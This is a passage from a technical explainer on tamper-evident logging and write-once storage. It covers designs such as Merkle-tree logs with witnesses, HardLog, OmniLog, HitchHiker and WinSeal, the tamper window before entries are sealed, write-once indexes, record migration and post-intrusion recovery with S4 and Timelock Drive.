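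Nitro runs in eBPF, a part of the Linux kernel that runs small added programs after checking that they are safe. An administrator can therefore install it without the kernel rebuild that KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 require. However, eBPF forbids open-ended loops, allows little memory and cannot use the processor's special instructions for the common AES cipher. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose Chaskey, a lightweight keyed hash that runs about eight times as fast as AES does without those instructions. They also shortened the log entries, which averaged 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850 for the standard Linux audit program.

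In experiments, QuickLog2 added between 15.9% and 895.1% to the test programs' processor time. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of earlier systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower with everyday programs such as a web browser.

The systems also differed greatly in how many entries they lost when the machine was very busy:

| Stress test | QuickLog2 | eAudit, which has no seals | Nitro |
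|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server | 93.92% | 1.94% | 0.37% |
| File search | 97.96% | 2.65% | 1.91% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.92% | 0% | 0% |

Lost entries are a problem for a sealed log. If the system drops an entry before sealing it, the log still passes the check and nobody notices the gap. If it drops the entry afterwards, the log fails the check even though nobody tampered with it. An intruder might also flood the machine with activity to make it drop entries. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate count of dropped entries and an alert when that count rises.

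### Logs that anyone can check

The schemes described so far rely on a secret that the auditor shares with the host. A dishonest auditor could use it to forge the log, and a dishonest owner could copy the keys before the software erases them. These schemes suit a company that fears intruders, but they give an investigator little protection against tampering by the company itself.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) assumes that the log server is dishonest from the start. The server arranges the entries in a hash tree like Venti's and signs the root each time it adds an entry. Anyone can check an entry against a signed root without a secret key.

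With four entries, the server hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It then computes the rest of the tree:

left = H(a, b)

right = H(c, d)

root = H(left, right)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the server sends the entry together with *d* and *left*. The reader hashes the entry to get *c*, computes *right* and then the root, and compares the result with the signed root. This is called an inclusion proof, and *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that it needs one hash for each level below the root. A log of a million entries has 20 such levels, because 2^20 is just over a million, so the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

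For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach compare an 800-megabyte proof from a hash chain with a 3-kilobyte proof from their prototype. At the same size per entry, a hash chain's proof would be about 10 megabytes for a million entries.

The reader must also check that the server has not rewritten older entries since the last visit. Suppose the reader has the root of a three-entry log, and the server has since added a fourth entry. The server sends *left*, c and d. The reader computes the old root from *left* and c, and the new root from all three. If both match the signed roots, the new log contains the same first three entries. This is called a consistency proof, and for a log of a million entries it takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

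Crosby and Wallach tested their prototype on 80 million real log entries. One processor core handled 1,750 entries a second, or 10,500 when other machines computed the signatures. Their design can also delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which helps a company that must destroy records on time.

The proofs work only if somebody asks for them. Whoever controls the server can safely alter an entry if they know that nobody will check it. Answering some questions also requires downloading the whole log, which Google expects only a small number of dedicated auditors to do.

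### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest log server can present a split view by keeping two trees. It might show an investigator a log in which the program in entry 3 never gained administrator rights, and show everyone else the real one. Each tree has its own signed root, and each reader gets valid proofs for the tree they see. No proof can expose the split view, because each proof is checked only against the root that the reader already has. The investigator and another reader could detect it by comparing their roots for the same number of entries, which would differ.

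Crosby and Wallach want clients to pass every signed root on to auditors, who exchange them with one another. Alternatively, the server can publish its roots in a place where everyone sees the same ones. Either way, at least one honest auditor has to receive both roots to detect that the server signed conflicting versions of the log.

Witnesses make the comparison before a reader accepts the root. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed for each log:

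1. The server sends the witness a new root, with a consistency proof from the last root the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof. If it is correct, the witness signs the new root and remembers it.
3. The reader accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

An honest witness will not sign both versions of a split log, because the server cannot produce a consistency proof from one to the other. Suppose there are n witnesses and the reader requires k signatures. The server needs k signatures for each version, and any two groups of k witnesses have at least 2k − n members in common. Each of those members would have to sign both versions, so the server fails if fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest. With seven witnesses, the choices are:

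| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses the log can tolerate | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

Requiring five or six of the seven witnesses is probably best for most logs. Requiring all seven would let any one witness stop the log by switching off its machine. The witnesses should also have different owners and run on different systems, since one intruder who steals several witnesses' keys can do as much harm as several dishonest witnesses.

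Witnesses are also vulnerable to rollback. If an operator restores a witness from an old backup, it loses its record of the roots it has signed since then and may sign a conflicting version. It needs reliable storage for its latest root, which a monotonic counter, for example, can provide. A witness's signature also doesn't show that the entries are true, because the witness receives only hashes.

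Certificate Transparency is the largest system of public logs. It records the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time, usually a day. The browser normally checks only this promise, so a dishonest operator could break it or show a split view. Chrome reduces the risk by requiring promises from logs run by at least two operators. In 2025 Chrome did not require witnesses, although newer logs publish their roots in a format that witnesses can sign.

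Other systems already used witnesses by then. Sigsum, a public log for software signatures, lets each user list trusted witnesses and set how many of their signatures to require. The user's program rejects any entry without enough signatures, and it can check this offline because the proof comes with the software. Google's Armored Witness project gave volunteers small dedicated devices that run witness programs. Cloudflare checks and signs each new version of WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys, which protects users from WhatsApp acting alone but not from both companies acting together.

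A company can use witnesses and still keep its server logs private, because it sends out only the root, which is 32 bytes long and reveals practically nothing about the entries. Its auditor, its insurer and a business partner could each run a witness. If the log server sends the witnesses a new root every minute, even the server's owner can secretly change only the last minute of entries.

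## Protecting records before they reach the store

An append-only store protects a log entry only after the entry arrives. Until then, the entry is in the host's memory, where an intruder who takes over the kernel can erase it.

In the three-entry log, for example, entry 3 records the program gaining administrator rights. That entry may still be in memory when the program takes over the kernel. If the program deletes it there, the store holds a genuine log that ends just before the break-in succeeded.

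### Why entries wait

An audit log records system calls, which are requests from programs to the kernel. An entry usually reaches the store in four steps:

1. A program makes a system call.
2. The kernel writes an entry about the call to a buffer, which is an area of memory where entries wait.
3. A logging program collects the waiting entries in a batch.
4. The logging program sends the batch to the store.

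The kernel normally carries out the system call without waiting for steps 3 and 4.

Batching saves time because every message has a fixed overhead. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado) reports that sending one 512-byte block over a USB 3.0 link took about 90 microseconds, and sending 2,000 blocks together took 4.4 milliseconds. Sending the 2,000 blocks one at a time would take 0.18 seconds, or 41 times as long. The link could carry about 11,000 entries a second if each were sent separately, while a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands.

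Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, call the waiting period the tamper window. They found that under heavy load it lasted 1 to 10 seconds in auditd and sysdig, two widely used Linux tools. In eAudit, a research system, it lasted about 75 milliseconds under load, but on an idle machine it was typically 7 seconds, and a few entries waited almost 100 seconds. Each processor core in eAudit had its own queue, which no other core could empty, so entries could wait a long time on an idle core. The researchers discovered the idle delay by accident, when their script failed to start the test workload. A buyer should therefore measure the delay on an idle machine as well as a busy one.

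The number of entries at risk depends on the delay and on how fast the host produces entries:

entries at risk = entries per second × delay in seconds

A server that writes 500,000 log lines a day produces about six a second, so a 10-second delay exposes about 60 of them and a 15-millisecond delay usually exposes none. In the HardLog tests, Redis, a fast in-memory database, produced 313,000 audit entries a second. At that rate, a 10-second delay exposes over three million entries and a 15-millisecond delay about 4,700. Cutting the delay to milliseconds therefore matters a great deal for a log of system calls but very little for an ordinary log of logins and errors, for which even Socarrat's one-second delay is short.

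### HardLog and the 15-millisecond bound

HardLog, published in 2022, stores the log on a separate device that accepts new entries from the host but no changes to old ones. The prototype cost $120 and consisted of a single-board computer and an SSD, connected to the host by USB. Unlike Socarrat, HardLog adds code to the host's kernel. This code determines how urgently to send each entry.

Ahmad and colleagues class 11 system calls as critical. These calls start or trace programs or change permissions, and attackers usually need one of them to run their own code with high privileges. The kernel delays a critical call until the device confirms that it has received the call's log entry and everything else in the buffer. If the call then gives an attacker control of the kernel, the record of how it happened is already on the device, beyond the attacker's reach.

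Another 33 system calls, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. Their entries follow within a fixed time:

longest delay = 2 × time to send a full buffer + c

Here c is the short time needed to free the processor and the link. The factor of 2 allows for an entry that arrives just after the host starts sending a batch and has to wait for the next one. A 1-megabyte buffer takes about 6 milliseconds to send, which gives 12 milliseconds plus c. When the researchers flooded the kernel with events, no entry waited longer than 15 milliseconds. A 10-megabyte buffer would let programs run faster, but it raised the longest delay to 83 milliseconds.

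An attacker with an ordinary account might try to slow the sending of log entries before taking over the kernel. The sending code therefore runs at the highest priority and has its own share of the processor's cache. If the buffer fills up, the kernel pauses the programs producing entries instead of dropping any. This protects the log but also lets an attacker slow the machine.

HardLog slowed eight common programs by an average of 6.3%, compared with 9.5% for auditd, which leaves its log unprotected on the host. The slowdown with HardLog varied widely between programs and was 48% for Redis. GNU Octave, a program for numerical calculation, made 73 critical calls a second and ran slower with HardLog than with auditd.

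The device confirms receipt when entries reach its memory, before it writes them to disk. An intruder who could cut the power between those two steps would destroy the entries, so the design requires a backup power supply that lasts about a second. Buyers of any logging device should ask whether it confirms receipt when entries are in memory or only once they are on disk.

An ordinary WORM product would be a poor substitute for the device. A commercial WORM USB drive took 128 milliseconds to accept the same megabyte, and a WORM memory card took 24. By the formula, the longest delay would grow to at least 256 milliseconds with the drive or 48 with the card.

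### Faster attacks and missing entries

Later measurements show that attacks can take less than the 15 milliseconds that Ahmad and colleagues thought was short enough. The attacks they had examined could easily take hundreds of milliseconds. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reports that a simple kernel attack tampered with the waiting entries in about 5 milliseconds. Mishra and Sekar timed 15 published attacks, each from its start until it had stopped the logging program, and the three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds.

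The 5 milliseconds covers only the final step, tampering with the log. Gaining control of the kernel takes additional time, during which earlier entries can reach the store. Some entries may therefore survive under a 15-millisecond bound, but the 8-millisecond attack could fit entirely within it.

Gandhi and colleagues also raised the more basic problem that the host may never create the entries. Administrators choose which system calls to record, and they usually leave out the frequent ones to save time. The researchers collected 164 published kernel exploits, programs that demonstrate a flaw, and compared the system calls in their code with seven sets of audit rules. Under the six sets that came from security standards or a commercial product, between 60 and 122 of the exploits left no trace. The seventh, which HardLog and other research systems use, missed 11 exploits entirely and recorded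 on average only 15.4% of the relevant calls.

The comparison used the exploits' code without running it, and it left out other intruder actions, such as logging in. However, the exploit writers had not tried to avoid the audit rules, and a careful attacker would. Reducing the delay from seconds to milliseconds does not protect an event that the rules don't cover, so an administrator should review the rules first.

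### OmniLog

Gandhi and colleagues designed OmniLog to record every system call and protect each entry before the call goes ahead. A USB device is too slow for this, so OmniLog uses part of the host's own memory that the operating system cannot reach.

A small program called the monitor guards this memory. It runs with higher privileges than the operating system, either in the processor's secure firmware or in a hypervisor, the layer of software that runs virtual machines. For each system call, the kernel creates a compact entry and passes it to the monitor, which copies it into the protected memory. The kernel carries out the call only after the monitor has copied the entry. On an Intel processor, creating and copying an entry took about 5,300 cycles, or roughly a microsecond.

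A second trusted component later writes the entries to a disk that the operating system cannot use. The monitor intercepts any command to shut down or restart the machine and saves the waiting entries first, so an intruder cannot erase them that way. It cannot save them if someone unplugs the machine.

OmniLog slowed programs by an average of 3.2% on an Arm machine and 3.6% on an Intel one. Recording every call did not always produce a bigger log, because OmniLog's entries were about a fifth the size of auditd's. In one test of Memcached, another in-memory database, OmniLog's log was 778 megabytes, while auditd's was 3.3 gigabytes with the research rule set. For SQLite, which reads and writes files through calls that the rule set omits, OmniLog's log was 5.9 gigabytes and auditd's was 11 megabytes.

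OmniLog's Intel prototype had a large trusted computing base because its monitor was part of KVM, Linux's full hypervisor, and a second copy of Linux wrote to the disk. Gandhi and colleagues chose this design for convenience and recommend a much smaller hypervisor. Neither prototype could yet send its log to an administrator.

### HitchHiker

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches*, criticised OmniLog as too large and too slow. They rebuilt its copying method on an Arm board and recorded application and network logs as well as system calls. In their tests, the method slowed desktop programs by 8% and servers by 26%, with Redis slowed the most, by over 52%. These figures are much higher than those OmniLog's designers reported, but the machines, workloads and types of log were all different.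 A buyer would do better to test the real workload than to rely on either set of figures.

HitchHiker lets entries collect in a buffer and then locks the whole buffer. A hardware timer goes off every millisecond, or as often as every tenth of a millisecond. Each time, a monitor in the firmware withdraws the operating system's permission to use the buffer, and the kernel continues with an empty one. Locking 64 kilobytes this way takes about 4,600 processor cycles, whereas copying them takes about 401,000. For a single 64-byte entry, copying would take fewer cycles, so locking saves time only when entries arrive in batches.

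The longest delay was just over the timer's interval. To test whether this was short enough, Zhang and colleagues tried ten published kernel attacks and ran the fastest one 50 times. It took about 12.4 milliseconds from start to finish and produced 1,407 log entries on average. The table gives the number of entries that the attack managed to erase:

| Timer interval | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
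| 0.1 ms | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 ms | 3 | 16 | 35 |
| 15 ms | 7 | 618 | All |

At 1 millisecond, every lost entry came from the attack's final step, so the record of how the attacker gained control survived. Reducing the time from 15 milliseconds to 1 therefore helps a lot, and reducing it below 1 millisecond helps much less.

The last row is meant to represent HardLog, but it probably makes HardLog look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran HitchHiker with a slower timer, and this setup did not send records immediately at critical calls, as HardLog does.

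HitchHiker slowed desktop programs by 1.8% and servers by 9.9%. Its trusted computing base is about 32,000 lines of code, compared with more than 862,000 for a system based on KVM. Its weakest assumption is that the kernel will keep the timer at the highest priority until the moment of the takeover. A flaw in the kernel might let an attacker change that priority shortly before then. The researchers proposed fixing this by letting only the monitor control the timer settings, but had not built the fix.

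### WinSeal and the remote server

HardLog needs a special device, and OmniLog and HitchHiker need changes to the kernel and a monitor beneath it. Mishra and Sekar designed WinSeal so that an administrator could install it on an ordinary Linux machine. It sends entries over the network to a server that lets hosts add records but not change or remove them. Like Nitro, a 2025 sealing system of the same generation, WinSeal builds on eAudit.

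WinSeal fixes eAudit's problem with idle queues by letting any processor core empty any queue. Whenever a core handles a system call, it also checks one other core's queue. A quiet machine may make too few system calls for this to work, so a background program also wakes up every 2 milliseconds and triggers a check of all the queues.

In tests, 90% of the delays were below 5 milliseconds, on busy and idle machines alike, and all were below 10. This is better than HardLog's bound for non-critical calls, but WinSeal cannot guarantee it because it does not control the network. If the connection fails for five minutes, the tamper window grows to five minutes.

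WinSeal can therefore also seal each entry with a keyed hash, using a new key each time. It numbers the entries and chooses each key by the entry's number, so losing one entry does not prevent an auditor from checking the next. WinSeal sends the starting value for a new set of keys to the server inside the log, well before the host uses the keys.

WinSeal slowed the test programs by 9.5%, or 15% with seals. The demanding tests used up to eight cores and averaged 1.27 million system calls a second at the top setting. Mishra and Sekar also compared WinSeal with its rivals by dividing each system's slowdown by auditd's. The result was 3.3% for WinSeal with seals, 10% for OmniLog and 56% for HardLog. This comparison favours WinSeal, because auditd was exceptionally slow under the heavy loads used to test it.

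| | HardLog | OmniLog | HitchHiker | WinSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where entries become safe | USB device | Protected memory on the host | Locked buffer on the host | Remote server |
| Longest delay | None for critical calls, 15 ms for others | None | About 1 ms or 0.1 ms | Under 10 ms in tests, longer if the network fails |
| Average slowdown reported by its designers | 6.3% | 3.2% to 3.6% | Under 6% | 9.5%, or 15% with seals |
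| What the owner must trust | The device's software and the administrator's keys | The monitor and the component that writes to disk | The monitor and a small log program | The remote server and, for prompt delivery, the network |

All four also depend on the host's kernel to create accurate entries until an attacker takes control of it. WinSeal is the most practical choice for most companies today, because its software is public and runs on standard Linux. A device like HardLog would be better for a laptop that often leaves the office network, if a manufacturer sold one.

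### After the takeover

An intruder who controls the kernel can stop the logging, invent events or keep entries from leaving the machine. No store can repair this, and Gandhi and colleagues call all entries created after a compromise worthless. They trace the problem to a 1974 security evaluation of the operating system Multics, which pointed out that attackers could use software flaws to tamper with audit data.

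Some research systems avoid relying on the kernel by recording events from a hypervisor. But a hypervisor has direct access only to memory and processor activity, so these systems must infer which user opened which file. Researchers call this difficulty the semantic gap. Because of it, OmniLog leaves the creation of log entries to the kernel, and so cannot protect records of events that happen after an attacker takes over the kernel.

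An investigator can still learn from signs that the intruder does not fully control, such as a gap in the numbering. If the store receives entries 5,000 and 5,004, three entries are missing, but overload or a crash may have lost them, as with sealed logs. Ahmad and colleagues point out that administrators already get too many false alarms, and Mishra and Sekar leave it to the administrator to decide whether a gap counts as an attack.

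A heartbeat is a short message sent at regular intervals, so its absence shows that records have stopped arriving. Seals that a running server writes at fixed intervals serve the same purpose. Suppose the host sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the store alerts an administrator after three are missing. An intruder who switches off the logging will trigger the alert within about half a minute. The store must send this alert itself, over a connection that does not pass through the host. HardLog's device cannot do this because its only route to the administrator runs through the host, and the HardLog paper suggests giving it a network card. The logging program must also deliver heartbeats promptly when the machine is quiet. eAudit's original queues could have delayed them long enough for a healthy host to trigger the alert.

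A missing heartbeat is a sign that something may be wrong, but a compromised host can keep sending heartbeats while it hides everything else. Administrators should therefore not treat regular heartbeats as evidence that a host has not been compromised.

To detect convincing but false logs from a compromised host, an investigator needs a record that the host did not make. A network monitor on a separate machine can provide one by recording which addresses the host exchanges data with, when, and how much. If the monitor records 40 gigabytes leaving the host for an unknown address at 3:00 on Saturday morning, while the host's log contains only heartbeats, then the log is incomplete. Either an intruder suppressed the entries or the audit rules never covered such transfers. The network logs that HitchHiker collects cannot serve this purpose after a takeover, because the host's own kernel produces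 them.

Logs on other machines can also contradict the host's records. A file server like S4 logs every request it receives, and a login server keeps its own list of who signed in and from where.

| Sign | What it shows | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry numbers | Entries were lost on the way to the store | Overload or a crash |
| Missing heartbeats | The host has stopped sending, or its messages no longer arrive | Power cut, network fault or planned shutdown |
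| Network traffic with no matching log entry | The log does not cover everything the host did | Audit rules that leave out such events |

A network monitor misses anything that happens entirely inside the host, such as an intruder reading a file, and encryption usually hides the contents of the traffic. Ahmad and colleagues add that a company's monitor cannot cover a laptop on an employee's home network. The monitor should also send its records to an append-only store and, like machines that record each other's chain values, should not share an administrator's password with the host.

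## Finding, reading and restoring old records

A record can survive in the store for years and still be lost to the person who asks for it. Hsu and Ong therefore require protection for storage, discovery and delivery. They give an example of how each can fail even though nobody has altered a single data block on the WORM disk:

- *Storage.* A record consists of blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a piece of metadata lists them in order. If the metadata is on rewritable storage, an insider can write a new block 3′ and change the list to 1, 2, 3′, 4. The old block 3 is still on the disk but no longer belongs to the record.
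- *Discovery.* An index has entries for records A and B. If an insider removes the entry for B, searches no longer find it.
- *Delivery.* A record passes through a storage manager, a database and a content manager on its way to the investigator. Companies update these programs all the time, so an insider can add a filter that swaps record A for an altered version.

The simple fix for the first problem is to put the metadata, including the creation date, in WORM storage too. For delivery, Hsu and Ong suggest that the vendor publish the layout of the disk so that investigators can read it with their own code. Investigators could also install their own clean copy of the retrieval software. A third suggestion, publishing the retrieval code for outsiders to examine, is weaker because investigators still have to know that the server runs the published version.

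An investigator who checks Strong WORM's signatures and consecutive numbers on a separate computer will notice if a filter has altered a record or left one out.

Hsu and Ong also want a program to check each write by looking up the new record as an investigator would and comparing the result with the original. This test catches a faulty index on the same day, but not a filter that someone installs a year later. An auditor should therefore repeat the test on a random sample of old records, from a machine the company's administrators do not control.

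### An index that nobody can rearrange

Ordinary database indexes move their entries around to keep searches fast. WORM storage does not allow this, so earlier write-once indexes copied the changed parts or added new pointers that overrode the old ones. *TS-Trees*, by Pei, Lau and Yu, explains that an adversary can exploit either method, by leaving an entry out of a copy or by adding an overriding pointer that leads to a forgery.

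Zhu and Hsu (2005), in *Fossilized Index*, proposed an index that never moves an entry or changes the path to it. Hsu, Ong and Zhu (2006), in *System, method, and service for organizing data for fast retrieval*, a patent application, describe how it works. The index is a tree of small tables. At each level, a hash function turns the record's number x into a slot:

h(x) = ((ax + b) mod p) mod r

"Mod" means the remainder after division, p is a prime larger than any record number, and r is the number of slots to choose from. The system picks a and b at random for each level and keeps them fixed.

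In a small example, each table has four slots and room for two child tables below it. Level 0 therefore has slots 0 to 3, and each step down offers slots 0 to 7, spread over two tables. With p = 101, the functions might be:

- level 0: ((3x + 1) mod 101) mod 4
- level 1: ((5x + 2) mod 101) mod 8
- level 2: ((7x + 4) mod 101) mod 8

Suppose the host stores records 10, 18 and 2, in that order. Each record goes into the first empty slot on its path:

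| Record | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Slot 3 is empty, so the record goes here | | |
| 18 | Slot 3 contains record 10 | Slot 4 is empty, so the record goes here | |
| 2 | Slot 3 contains record 10 | Slot 4 contains record 18 | Slot 2 is empty, so the record goes here |

To find record 18, a search looks in slot 3, finds record 10 there, moves down to slot 4 and finds record 18. Adding record 2 did not change this path, and no later record can, because both slots are full and no one can empty a slot in the WORM store. If an insider adds a forged record under the number 18, it is stored on a lower level, so the search reaches the genuine record first and stops there.

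A search for record 6, which nobody stored, leads to slot 3 and then to slot 0 on level 1. Record 6 would have gone in that slot, which is empty, so the search can stop.

Choosing a and b at random prevents an adversary from picking record numbers that all collide, which would turn the tree into one long list. The tree also stays shallow, because each table has 256 slots and 256 child tables, so three levels have room for 256 + 256² + 256³, or about 16.8 million, entries.

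Pei and colleagues object that an adversary could hide the records below a level by changing that level's hash function, and that nobody would notice without scanning the whole database. One version of the method in the patent application addresses this by making the sequence of functions unchangeable. A buyer should check that the product keeps a and b in WORM storage along with the tree.

Their other objection, which is harder to meet, is that hashing scatters neighbouring values, so the index cannot efficiently find all payments between March and May. Pei and colleagues designed an ordered tree for such searches. It stays balanced by leaving some positions empty for later entries, but an adversary can misuse these gaps. For example, if 60 is in the right-hand branch below a gap and someone fills that gap with a false entry for 75, a search for 60 turns left at 75 and misses it. The design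 therefore includes a second tree without gaps, used only to check the first. The researchers tested the design in simulations. *Analysis of Indexing Structures for Immutable Data* (Yue, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compares three newer indexes, built for uses such as blockchains, that also make tampering evident.

Index entries must be deleted when their records expire, because an entry can reveal what the record contained. A store usually cannot delete anything as small as one entry, so Zhu and Hsu's index can group entries with similar expiry dates and delete each group together.

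### Searching by keyword

An investigator often has only a word to search for, such as the name of a shell company. A keyword index lists, for each word, the numbers of all the records that contain it. Each new record gets a higher number than the last, so these lists can be append-only.

Mitra, Hsu and Winslett designed such an index for WORM storage in 2006 and found that the main difficulty was speed. Indexing an e-mail with 500 different words requires adding an entry to each of 500 lists. An ordinary search engine would save up these entries and write them in batches, but an insider could remove an entry before it was written, as an intruder can with log entries in a buffer. Their index stores entries for many words in each list, so that the ends of all the lists fit in the store's fast memory and the index can add each record immediately. Searches are somewhat slower because they have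 to skip entries for other words.

To find records that contain two words, a search has to jump quickly through two lists. Mitra, Hsu and Winslett gave each entry a set of pointers that the store writes once. From record number n, pointer i leads to the first entry from n + 2^i up to, but not including, n + 2^(i+1). Suppose a list contains records 1, 2, 5 and 7, and the search wants 7:

1. From 1, the distance to 7 is 6, which lies between 4 and 8. Pointer 2 leads to record 5.
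2. From 5, the distance is 2, so pointer 1 leads to record 7.

The number of jumps grows only with the logarithm of the highest record number. As in the hash tree, later entries do not change the path to earlier ones.

### When investigators can scan everything

Sion and Winslett doubted that any of this was necessary. They argued that investigations usually last months or years, so investigators can read the entire store in the background and ignore the owner's index, except on very slow media. Hsu and Ong had already rejected scanning as impractical because of the volume of records and the work of piecing versions together.

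Read times support Sion and Winslett's view for small archives. At 200 megabytes a second, reading 10 terabytes takes about 14 hours. Reading a petabyte takes 58 days, which could be acceptable in a long investigation. A single tape drive reading 400 megabytes a second would need about 520 days to read a thousand full LTO-9 cartridges, so a tape archive of that size needs either many drives or a trustworthy index.

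Scanning works when investigators have time, direct access to the disks and the keys to any encrypted records. It is too slow for some enquiries, which Hsu and Ong say must produce every relevant record within days or even hours. More importantly, somebody must first suspect that a record is missing. An auditor who searches for a supplier's name and gets no results will normally conclude that no such records exist, and so will see no reason to order a two-month scan.

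A company without a write-once index can get much of the benefit by having an outside auditor rebuild the index from the stored records every quarter and compare it with the company's own. For a log archive of a few terabytes, one machine can do this overnight.

### Moving records to a new store

Records with long retention periods outlast their hardware and have to be copied to a new store. The new store accepts whatever the copying program writes, and then protects an altered record as firmly as a genuine one. After the owner scraps the old store, nobody can check the new records against the originals.

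Sion and Winslett still considered migration relatively straightforward, as long as a chain of trust connects the old store to the new one. The certificate in Sion's coprocessor design provides this link. Because the regulator's signature covers the identities of both stores, the owner cannot insert a third machine between them, alter the records there and present that machine as the original.

Ordinary archives have no such cards, but an auditor can do part of the same job:

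1. The auditor reads the old store from a separate computer and makes a signed list of every record's name, hash, creation date and retention date.
2. The owner copies the records and sets the same retention dates on the new store.
3. The auditor reads the new store, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. The auditor also looks up each record through the new index.
4. The owner keeps the old store until the comparison succeeds.

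The list includes creation dates because the new store may give every record the date of the move. The old index's guarantees end with the old store, so the third step has to include the new index. If the old store breaks down before anyone makes the list, the auditor can no longer use it to verify the copy and has to rely on hashes kept elsewhere.

Copying only the current files from a versioned store to a new one leaves the history behind. The simplest precaution is to disconnect the old store and keep it in a locked room for one full detection window. By then, the new store will have built up its own history covering that window.

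### Reading the history from a clean machine

An administrator recovering a whole machine after an intrusion cannot rely on that machine to read the store, because its compromised software can show a clean file where the disk contains an infected one. The administrator should therefore disconnect the machine and read the store from a computer the intruder never controlled.

The usual way to recover from a break-in is to reformat the disk, reinstall the operating system and load the users' files from the last good backup. *Intrusion Detection, Diagnosis, and Recovery with Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2002) describes how S4 replaces these steps with one command. The command copies the old contents forward as a new version, so everything written since the break-in stays in the history pool. Users can return to work the same day, and the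 administrator can study the intrusion afterwards.

The restored system still has the flaw that let the intruder in, and any stolen passwords still work. The administrator has to fix the flaw and change the passwords before reconnecting the machine.

### Estimating when the intrusion began

The restore command needs a date, which depends on when the intrusion began. In the example of Tuesday's log, the first sign of trouble might be Friday's edit. The lines deleted in that edit, which S4 still has, show a login from an unfamiliar address on Tuesday. The edit meant to hide the intrusion therefore helps correct its estimated date from Friday to Tuesday.

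Intruders often copy tools onto a machine and delete them after use. S4 keeps a copy of any that reached the disk, and these tools can show which weakness the intruder used. S4 also stamps every change with its own time, so an intruder cannot disguise the order of events by altering the dates on files. The administrator can use the read requests in the audit log to see who opened a file after the intruder changed it.

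Tracing the effects of tampering from file to file soon becomes unmanageable. If every file a person writes after opening a tampered one counts as suspect, the list grows very long, and the chance that any one file is affected falls with each step. Strunk and colleagues also note that information can travel by printout or word of mouth, which storage devices do not record.

Some tools never reach the store because they exist only in the host's memory, or because the host deletes them before it sends its cached writes. A restart removes any program that exists only in memory, which is another reason to restart the host from a clean image. An intruder can also encrypt stored tools and keep the key in memory, which leaves S4 with a copy that nobody can read without the key.

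### How long S4 took to restore files

Strunk and colleagues recorded the activity of a file server that about 30 people used for programming and writing. They replayed one to six days of it on S4 and then restored the original state. They tried two ways of finding the files to restore. One compared every file's attributes, such as size and date, at the two points in time, and the other used S4's audit log.

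| Days undone | Files restored | Time when comparing all files | Time when using the audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3,208 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 2 | 349 | 3,311 seconds | 139 seconds |
| 4 | 361 | 3,350 seconds | 198 seconds |
| 6 | 362 | 3,325 seconds | 213 seconds |

The comparison took almost an hour even for seven files, because it made about 545,000 requests for file attributes. An intruder could also distort its results by resetting the dates on altered files. The audit log avoids both problems.

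The number of restored files hardly rose after the second day. Most of the files that people changed were temporary files they created and deleted within the period, so there was nothing to restore.

These figures cover only legitimate activity, and ransomware would change far more files. S4 copied 2.55 files a second, so restoring 100,000 encrypted files would have taken about 11 hours. Modern hardware is much faster, but a buyer should time a full restore as well as a small one.

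### How Timelock Drive rejects a forged history

S4 keeps the list of versions inside the device, where the host cannot edit it. Timelock Drive leaves that list to the host, so an intruder could add a forged file and claim it dates from last month. Rosenblum and colleagues reject such forgeries by using lock times, which the checker records from its own clock whenever the host locks a block. Any block the host locked before the intrusion must also have been written before it.

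Recovery then works as follows:

1. The administrator chooses a time for the start of the intrusion.
2. The recovery software reads the whole version log from the drive and ignores every entry with a later lock time.
3. For each address on the disk, it takes the newest remaining entry, which gives the location of the last good version.
4. The administrator resets all the software on the host and starts the versioning program with this list of locations.

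With hourly checkpoints, recovery can also discard legitimate changes that the host did lock. If the host locks its data at 2:00 and 3:00 and the intrusion begins at 2:40, a change made at 2:10 is lost because it was not locked until 3:00, too late to establish that it was made before the break-in.

If the intruder's files might serve as evidence, the administrator should first copy the whole drive, since the restarted system may reuse the space those files occupy. The recovered data also needs new locks, because the intruder may have released some of its blocks.

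A company with several drives has to match their clocks, which run independently. In Rosenblum and colleagues' design, the host regularly writes the same marker to every drive and locks it. On one drive, the recovery software finds the last marker before the intrusion, allowing a margin for clock drift. It then looks up when that marker was locked on each of the others, which gives every drive a safe time to return to.

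To measure recovery time, the researchers ran each recorded workload, overwrote every address it had used and then restored the data. Timelock Drive took up to about a minute and was somewhat slower than LVM, a common Linux tool for snapshots.

The time grows with the number of writes in the version log, and a real server's log would be much longer. The example server writes 20 gigabytes a day, or about 4.9 million blocks. Each log block lists 511 of them, so 40 days of history fill about 382,000 log blocks. If a magnetic disk needs 10 milliseconds to reach each one, reading the log takes about 64 minutes, which is still a short wait after a serious intrusion. Hourly checkpoints would shorten that time, because a block that changes many times in an hour needs only one entry.

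### What a wrong estimate costs

Rosenblum and colleagues leave it to forensic analysts to estimate when the intrusion happened. If the estimate is too late, lock times do not help, because everything the intruder wrote before the estimated time is treated as genuine.

Suppose an intruder breaks into the example server at noon on day 10, and the administrator finds out on day 24. The 14 days of writes in between, about 280 gigabytes, are suspect whatever the administrator does. The estimate determines the rest:

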